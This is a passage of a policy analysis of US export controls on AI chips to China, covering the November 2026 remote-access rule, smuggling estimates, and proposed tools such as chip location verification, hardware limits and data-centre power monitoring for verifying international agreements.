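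The conditions in the Federal Register limit a product's shipments to China to half of what American customers receive. They also forbid the manufacturer to divert factory capacity from those customers. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. To fill those orders under the cap, Nvidia would have had to ship more than four million to American customers. The institute also calculates that each H200 exported uses capacity that could have made newer B200 chips with 1.7 times the performance. If so, selling older chips to China also slows the growth of American compute, at least while factory capacity is the bottleneck.

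In 2026 Washington was still loosening the rules for some countries and tightening them for others. A BIS rule of July 2026 let the UAE's government and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence. Four months later, Washington added licence requirements for several other countries with large data-centre industries.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, makes this much harder by controlling the chips themselves.

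An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Re-exports and transfers within a foreign country need a licence on the same terms. BIS will review applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

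"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the computing power at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Training a leading model takes far more than this, but a company could still rent a few dozen chips to run a finished model without reaching the threshold.

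The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even one that had no part in the original export. Data centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. The government can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

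The rule also affects chip factories and packaging companies, which already have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in a restricted location. Finally, the rule formally removes the diffusion rule.

Some press accounts describe the rule differently from its text. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that it restricts exports to data centres in countries under arms embargoes, and that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences. In the text, the restriction depends on where the data centre's customer is based, and the 90 days apply to data centres that already serve customers based in those countries. Under Johnson's reading, the rule would have added little,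 because advanced chips already needed a licence to enter China.

The change still has gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals open to dispute, so companies may challenge them. The public can comment on the change until 19 January 2027.

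The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS, according to BIS's press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen this before. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years.

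### Pending bills and Nvidia's day in the Senate

Congress is considering laws that would make the controls harder for a president to relax. According to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of chips directly under export law, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through controls on chip shipments. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are.

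On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December, the House version of the bill contained the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says Congress was on course to pass them within days. It does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

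Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the same day Scott endorsed the bills. Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He now told senators that diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, and that Nvidia often could not identify the final users.

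In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of smuggling. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

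The senators and Huang also disagreed about legal sales. Huang wants the United States to get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He also wants American companies to compete abroad with older chips where the government allows it. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, called the sale of older chips to China "totally unacceptable". The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

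### China's countermeasures

Beijing says that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development. It has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of materials that chipmakers need and whose supply China dominates. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It announced much wider controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended them the following month as part of a trade truce.

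China has also limited its own purchases. In 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. These limits leave Chinese AI developers with less computing power in the short term, but they guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. The orders for two million H200s suggest that the developers would have preferred to buy Nvidia's chips.

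CSIS, reasoning as a Chinese planner might, expects three further responses. China could gather its best chips in a few very large clusters so that at least one laboratory keeps up. It could conceal its strengths and weaknesses, which would also make the effects of the controls harder to measure, since outsiders might learn of a Chinese advance one or two years late. And it could invest in less familiar kinds of chip and in algorithms that need less compute, where American controls matter less.

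### How many restricted chips reached China

The most widely quoted estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, excluding the models Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis tracks the production and destination of AI chips and compares the number shipped with the number installed in data centres outside China. It consistently finds more shipped than installed and attributes much of the difference to China.

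A small error in a large total can distort such a difference. If companies outside China had 30 gigawatts of chips installed and SemiAnalysis missed 5% of them, the omission would look like 1.5 gigawatts of smuggling. Chips in warehouses or unfinished buildings would also look smuggled. SemiAnalysis sells access to its data, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it accounts for these problems.

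Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade statistics, in which the server imports China recorded from Taiwan in 2026 were worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan recorded to China. One reason is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts toward China's figure but not Taiwan's. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which they consider too expensive for anything but AI servers. They estimate that this trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

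These statistics are good evidence of a large trade, but they do not account for 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would need about 0.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data. Some of the trade may also have been legal, because H200s sold under licence would look much the same in customs figures.

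The number of chips in 1.5 gigawatts is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* puts it at as many as 1.5 million, which assumes about a kilowatt per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the power used by other data centre equipment, the number of chips is closer to 750,000. Either number would be comparable to the number of AI chips Huawei makes in a year.

Erich Grunewald, who studies AI chip smuggling, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) uses the Megaspeed case to explain the problem. The United States can cut off access to a rented chip in Singapore by threatening the data centre's future supply, but a smuggled chip in China will keep working whatever Washington does. The November rule therefore puts the rented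 part of China's compute at risk but can only slow the growth of the smuggled part.

### The gap in compute and in models

CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Epoch AI's estimates of the two countries' shares of the world's AI compute imply a ratio of about seven to one. The ratios differ largely because CSIS counted chips regardless of their power, and China's are weaker. CSIS also assumed that Nvidia would steadily sell its chips for the Chinese market through 2025, but sales of one of those chips, the H20, were interrupted.

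About 2.7 million of the 4.6 million chips in CSIS's projection for China were Nvidia models that complied with the export rules at the time, so CSIS expected China to get more chips from legal sales of weakened models than from its own factories. The projection left out smuggled and rented chips. If Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China also left out all of these, and Grunewald is right that they provide almost half of the compute Chinese companies use, those companies would have the use of nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

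Huawei's output also depended on diversion. It obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) from TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projects 805,000 for 2025. The two years' output would need roughly two million dies, because the 910C, Huawei's most advanced model in those years, uses two dies and the older 910B uses one. The TSMC dies could have covered all of it, although Huawei also used some made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

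For this reason Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of what China can make alone. As the supply from TSMC runs out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's best machines, and on scarce high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's output is still far smaller than Nvidia's, which suggests that the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have been more effective than those on finished chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reached a similar judgement, comparing the controls on AI chips to Swiss cheese.

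The strongest Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in compute. CSIS attributes this to China already being able to gather enough chips in one place to match the clusters of about 100,000 that American companies were then using. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and use more efficient methods. CSIS expects the shortage to matter more by 2030, when it thinks training a single leading model could take millions of chips. Even if both countries' models are equally good, the country with more compute can run more copies of them.

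### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls say they preserve an American lead while it matters most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese demand supports their case, since companies with enough computing power of their own would not order two million chips of an older generation or run the risks of smuggling. China and the other destinations affected by the 2023 revision had brought in 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before it took effect. If China had kept buying at that rate, it would probably have a much larger share of the world's computing power than it does now.

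Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chip designers a protected market and push China to replace American technology. In an interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), Huang compared them with policies that he said drove the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared the controls a failure less than a year after they began, partly because SMIC had learned to make 7-nanometre chips. But as of 2026, China still produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does.

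Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls can reduce China's compute in the 2020s and leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. But the controls are not the only reason China seeks self-reliance. Beijing set targets for domestic chips years before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell. More American sales might therefore not have kept China dependent. Still, Beijing's distrust of American suppliers is probably due in large part to the controls and to how often Washington has changed them.

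The danger of conflict is harder to judge from the record. In the bargaining models, a government that expects to fall far behind has a reason to act early, and the controls are meant to make China fall behind in AI. The controls also reduce what China would lose if TSMC stopped production. In four years, however, China has responded with mineral restrictions, customs rules and subsidies, and has not used force over chips. This is somewhat reassuring, but China has also had access to a great deal of restricted computing power during those years. If the leaks made the controls easier to tolerate, closing them would increase both the American lead and the pressure on Beijing.

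Better data could settle several parts of the dispute, including how much compute China has, how much of it came through diversion, and whether SMIC can replace TSMC. But it could not show whether the delay justifies the controls' drawbacks, because that depends on when AI becomes decisive. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that the controls are justified if access to compute over the next few years will determine the balance of power for decades, and shortsighted if AI takes much longer to affect the world economy.

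The deadline of 17 February 2027 will test Grunewald's estimate of how much rented chips matter. If the estimate is right, Chinese developers should soon have noticeably less computing power for training, unless BIS grants many licences or the developers find replacements. If their computing power doesn't fall, either the estimate was too high or people are getting around the new rule, as they did earlier ones.

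## Technical and institutional means of governing compute

Several tools could make it harder to develop AI in secret or to break an agreement unnoticed, and some worked well in small tests in 2026. None of them gives the side behind in a race a reason not to attack. A guaranteed share of AI's benefits might, but nobody has worked out how to make such a guarantee credible.

### Customer checks and reports from cloud companies

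The simplest tool is to check who is buying the chips. An exporter collects the buyer's corporate records, traces its owners, looks for links to restricted companies and checks whether the order fits the buyer's business. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated ten ways of checking on exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. They consider thorough ownership checks moderately effective, and comparing orders with the buyer's line of business less effective. Ownership checks happen before the sale, so they can't reveal a later resale.

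A cloud company knows more about its customers than an exporter does because it deals with them continuously. Its billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier researchers who judged monitoring based on such records "highly feasible". A customer that rents 20,000 chips without a break for two months is probably training a large model, even if it told the company otherwise.

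Such records could have revealed, for example, where the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which the Institute for Progress called the best Chinese model at the time. The institute reports a White House claim that Moonshot used a cloud service to train the model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The November 2026 rule on remote access now gives cloud companies a strong reason to track such customers. But each company sees only its own customers, so a regulator would have to combine many companies' reports to learn how much computing power one developer was using.

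The reports would also need to be checked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. No export regulator yet carries out such audits. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the auditing because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but they think this would not fully make up the shortage.

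### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Satellite navigation signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading proposal for verifying a chip's location therefore times messages. A trusted server called a landmark, whose own location is known, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

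No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A message has to travel to the chip and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the realistic limit is about 100 × *t* kilometres.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore.

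| Reply time | Farthest the chip could be | Farthest through ordinary fibre | Could it be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 milliseconds | 900 km | 600 km | No |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Possibly |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Possibly |

A fast reply rules out China, but a slow one proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Using several landmarks narrows the possibilities, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from its landmark and the chip must lie inside all the resulting circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a claimed location by measuring how far it falls outside any of these circles. In the example, a six-millisecond reply would put Hainan at least 1,000 kilometres outside the circle. The landmarks' recorded positions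 must also be correct. Of the 169 measuring points that responded in that study, one gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong.

Location verification needs few new parts. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to update the software built into its chips, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher figure of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is still a small fraction of the billions of dollars the smuggling trade is worth.

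Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia went further in 2025 by introducing Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses data from servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, only a seventh of the number of H200s that Nvidia had in stock in January.

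Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). In March its industry association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its own tool makes the association's objection hard to sustain.

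It is less certain that tracking would stop much smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes timing checks backed by physical inspections as the best available approach. According to the paper, they would probably generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. A chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or switched off. Network routes can distort the timing, and the result is worthless if someone has extracted the chip's secret key or taken control of a landmark.

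Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a smuggling scheme that allegedly included showing inspectors dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald propose another check, in which BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner one or two days to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. If a tenth of a customer's chips were missing, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time. Data centres regularly replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should cause little disruption.

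### Limits inside the chip

Timing checks only monitor chips, while other proposals would make the chip itself enforce a rule. Nvidia's deliberately slowed A800 and H800 were crude examples. A fixed limit of this kind cannot be adjusted when the rules change or developers learn to work around it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes flexHEGs, devices whose rules could change. A processor protected against tampering would sit with the AI chip and check the chip's work against the current rules. It could keep the chip out of training runs above an agreed size. It could also measure its distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area.

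No company sells such a device, and existing chips may not be secure enough to support one. An owner might be able to remove a limit by restoring an older version of the built-in software. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but probably not enough. Governments might therefore have to wait for a new generation of chips, and the millions already installed would remain outside the system.

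A government that can remotely change the limits on another country's chips can use that control as a weapon. If Washington could switch off chips in China, Beijing would be foolish to depend on them, and a promise to share compute would be worth less. Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the legislation, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. An international agreement could require both sides to approve any rule change before a chip accepted it. That would make it harder for one side to suddenly disable the other's chips, but it would also let either side block an update.

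### Monitoring data centres to verify an agreement

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know where each other's chips were and what they were being used for. They could start by declaring their data centres and the work done in each. Inspectors would then look for undeclared data centres and for signs that declared ones were being used for other work.

Measuring electricity use is one way to check what a data centre is computing. Total consumption is a poor guide because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, climate models and other heavy computing can look much like AI training. Finer measurements reveal more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip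 was idle or running a trained model, then flagged anything different.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson reports that earlier programs, which learned to recognise training from examples, were 97% or 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but detected less than half of the training when it was disguised in some ways they had not learned from. Because the new program flags everything undeclared, its designers do not have to foresee each disguise.

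The result is impressive, but the test was very small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than leading models, and did not test the program against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade it. The method also depends on trustworthy recordings of permitted work. If someone trains a model while inspectors are making these recordings, the program can later miss the same activity without any warning.

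False alarms would be a problem in a large data centre. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could greatly reduce this number by ignoring alarms from single chips and looking for thousands that start together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre.

Another approach records the data that enter and leave an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors compute a short code, called a hash, from all of this traffic and note the time. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The method provides evidence of what the chips did, but governments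 still have to agree on what is allowed.

IFP also describes how inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the declared work, or how a trusted AI system could examine confidential files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of the files. IFP judges that none of these technologies is mature and that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a public-private consortium, a data centre built for verification, and a competition that is in effect a wargame with real hardware. Teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. The competition would test whether specific tools work, which the facilitator's secret question to players in Intelligence Rising does not.

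Better tools would matter most for limited agreements. IFP argues that governments today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, so an agreement to slow AI development might in practice mean stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building the means to halt all frontier development, which would leave fewer borderline cases to judge, but it lists as an open research question which chips governments would still have to monitor after a halt.

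Undeclared data centres are the hardest part. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because they concentrated on inspecting facilities. Satellites, heat sensors, spies and records of chip sales could all help find hidden data centres, but small errors would matter. If a country had 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Dean forecasts for China at the start of 2027, and inspectors could account for 95% of them, 250,000 would be unaccounted for. If each of those performed 10¹⁵ operations per second with no time lost, together they could match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in about six weeks.

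### Which of the games' failures the tools address

| Failure in the games | What could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A team develops AI in secret | Cloud reports, location checks and monitoring of data centres | Undeclared data centres |
| A signatory breaks a treaty | Monitoring that detects the breach in time to respond | Governments unwilling to respond |
| The side that is behind attacks | A guaranteed share of the benefits | Doubt that the guarantee will last |
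| A team steals its rival's model | Better computer security | A stolen model that runs on a few dozen chips |
| A team deploys unsafe AI | Time for testing, if an agreement slows the race | Uncertainty about whether the AI is safe |

Of the failures in Intelligence Rising, monitoring is best suited to Microsoft's secret research after signing a treaty. Even imperfect detection can discourage such cheating. In a numerical example from RAND's model of the race, each country gets 6 if both are cautious and 5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 6.6. If the other country detects the breach early enough to accelerate too, the cheater gets only 5. Cheating is therefore worse on average than mutual caution once the chance of detection exceeds 37.5%.

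A country with far fewer chips may detect cheating immediately and still be unable to match the breach in time. This fits the facilitators' observation that the teams that defected tended to have a lot of research capacity. An agreement between unequal countries may therefore need a penalty that doesn't depend on matching the breach, such as a cut in chip supplies, as well as better sensors.

Monitoring does little to prevent attacks by the side that is behind. As the bargaining models suggest, it can calm exaggerated fears, but it can also show a government how little time it has left. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent launched their joint operation after discovering what Alphabet was doing.

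Tracking chips does not protect a finished model from theft, which is one of the most common events in the games. IFP says that AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their models. It cites a RAND estimate that a small trial data centre designed to withstand such attacks would cost $37 million to $50 million. These tools also would not show whether a team's AI was safe, stop a persuasive AI from misleading officials, or settle Taiwan's political status.

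### The dilemma of spreading out chip production

When one island makes most of the world's advanced chips, an attack there can cut off the supply. The same concentration can let one company enforce a rule for nearly every customer. Spreading production across more places would make an attack less rewarding but could make the rule harder to enforce.

Spreading chip production beyond Taiwan would reduce the damage from losing Taiwan's supply. At recent growth rates, losing 90% of new supply would leave the world's stock of compute 55% below normal after a year. If Taiwan provided only 30% of new supply, losing all of it would leave the stock 18% below normal. With production spread out, an attacker would gain a much smaller advantage in AI. RAND's researchers argued that the United States and its allies would also find it easier to support Taiwan.

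The argument for concentrating chip production is that tracking, customer checks and any future treaty all depend on having few suppliers. If four governments hosted independent chipmakers and each had a 90% chance of enforcing an agreed rule, the chance that all four would enforce it would be 66%. IFP wants American chipmakers and their partners to keep producing nearly all AI chips, partly so that BIS can maintain a register of who owns the chips. Many people in Taiwan would also be reluctant to weaken the silicon shield.

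The dilemma is less severe if the new factories belong to the same companies. TSMC's plants in Arizona use the same ASML machines and have the same management as those in Taiwan, so they reduce what an attack on Taiwan could achieve without creating an independent supplier. Control weakens far more when a separate industry grows up around Huawei and SMIC, whose chips would not have to respond to American landmark servers. An agreement covering those chips would need Beijing's cooperation.

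Spreading production in this way would serve the United States better than either Taiwan or China. Taiwan would lose bargaining power, and China would lose a means of retaliation without gaining any chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably see the shift as preparation to withstand a war. The shift would also take years, during which they would know that their leverage was shrinking, like the declining country in models of preventive war. The United States could reduce this danger by combining the new factories with firmer commitments to Taiwan and a reliable supply of compute for China.

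### Guaranteeing others a share of compute

In the bargaining models, a rising country can prevent an attack by guaranteeing its rival a large enough share of future benefits. Sharing compute is one way to do this, but each method of sharing it has a different weakness.

Delivering chips to a rival's own data centres makes a promise to share computing power believable but also strengthens the rival. Renting out computing power carries less of this risk, but the owner can withdraw it at any time, and the rival would expect this to happen in the crisis that the promise was meant to prevent. A jointly run data centre in a third country might be a compromise, if neither side could shut it down alone. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) might help by letting shared chips run finished models but not train new ones above an agreed size.

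The size of the transfer is a serious obstacle. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power. To raise China's share of the two countries' total to 39%, the level in the simplest version of the bargaining example, the United States would have to hand over about a third of its own chips. No American government seems likely to do so. But the example concerned benefits in general, so money, medicines or access to advanced models might count towards the share and carry less military risk.

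The January 2026 licensing policy, which allowed limited H200 sales to China, was not such a guarantee because it capped sales instead of setting a minimum, and Washington could reverse it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression among the measures that might move countries from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement, but leaves their design to future research.

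A country can share computing power more easily with allies because it has less to fear from their strength. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and warns of deep dependence on foreign AI systems. An assured supply could give European governments a reason to help enforce export rules and would leave them less exposed to American policy changes. A similar assurance might make Brazil or Malaysia less reluctant to accept tracking. But it would not reassure China, which could see a larger allied bloc as more threatening.

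### Objections to governing through compute

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on compute. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after, with the same chips and training time. About six weeks later, it would take fewer than roughly 760 H100s, the threshold at which the November rule on remote access begins to apply.

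Supporters reply that the leaders benefit from efficient methods too, so a country with more compute can still do more with them. Finding these methods also takes many experiments, which need chips. This is a good defence of controls meant to preserve a lead for a year or two, but a weaker defence of a treaty meant to stop anyone from gaining a dangerous ability. As methods improved, inspectors would have to keep lowering the compute limit and watching smaller data centres, until monitoring became impractical or too intrusive. Such a treaty could delay the ability's spread and allow time to prepare, but could not prevent it indefinitely.

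Controls may also drive customers to other suppliers. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission that cheap Chinese AI models were undercutting American services and reducing US leverage as a supplier. Even large American companies use the Chinese models, because running them on their own servers avoids sending sensitive data to another company. Buyers who dislike American tracking might turn to Chinese chips for similar reasons.

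But models are much easier to supply than chips. Anyone can copy an open model, while a memory shortage limits Huawei's chip output, which is still tiny beside Nvidia's. For the next few years, most large buyers will have no real alternative. IFP adds that reliable location checks could let Washington approve more sales to friendly countries, which would give buyers a reason to accept the checks. The objection will grow stronger if China solves its memory shortage, and it already applies more to remote shutdown than to a timing check.

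Monitoring could also expose trade and military secrets. The best designs collect very little. Timing gives only a rough location, a current sensor does not read the data on a chip, and a hash hides the traffic it represents. CSET proposes that a certified third party run the landmarks, so that neither chip companies nor the government would control the system alone. Still, patterns of activity could reveal when a company was training a new model and roughly how large the model was. A government that feared sabotage would worry more about a full register of data centres, which an attacker could use as a list of targets. Rivals can already see the largest sites from space, so they would learn most from the register about small sites and spare capacity, which a government expecting an attack would want to keep hidden.
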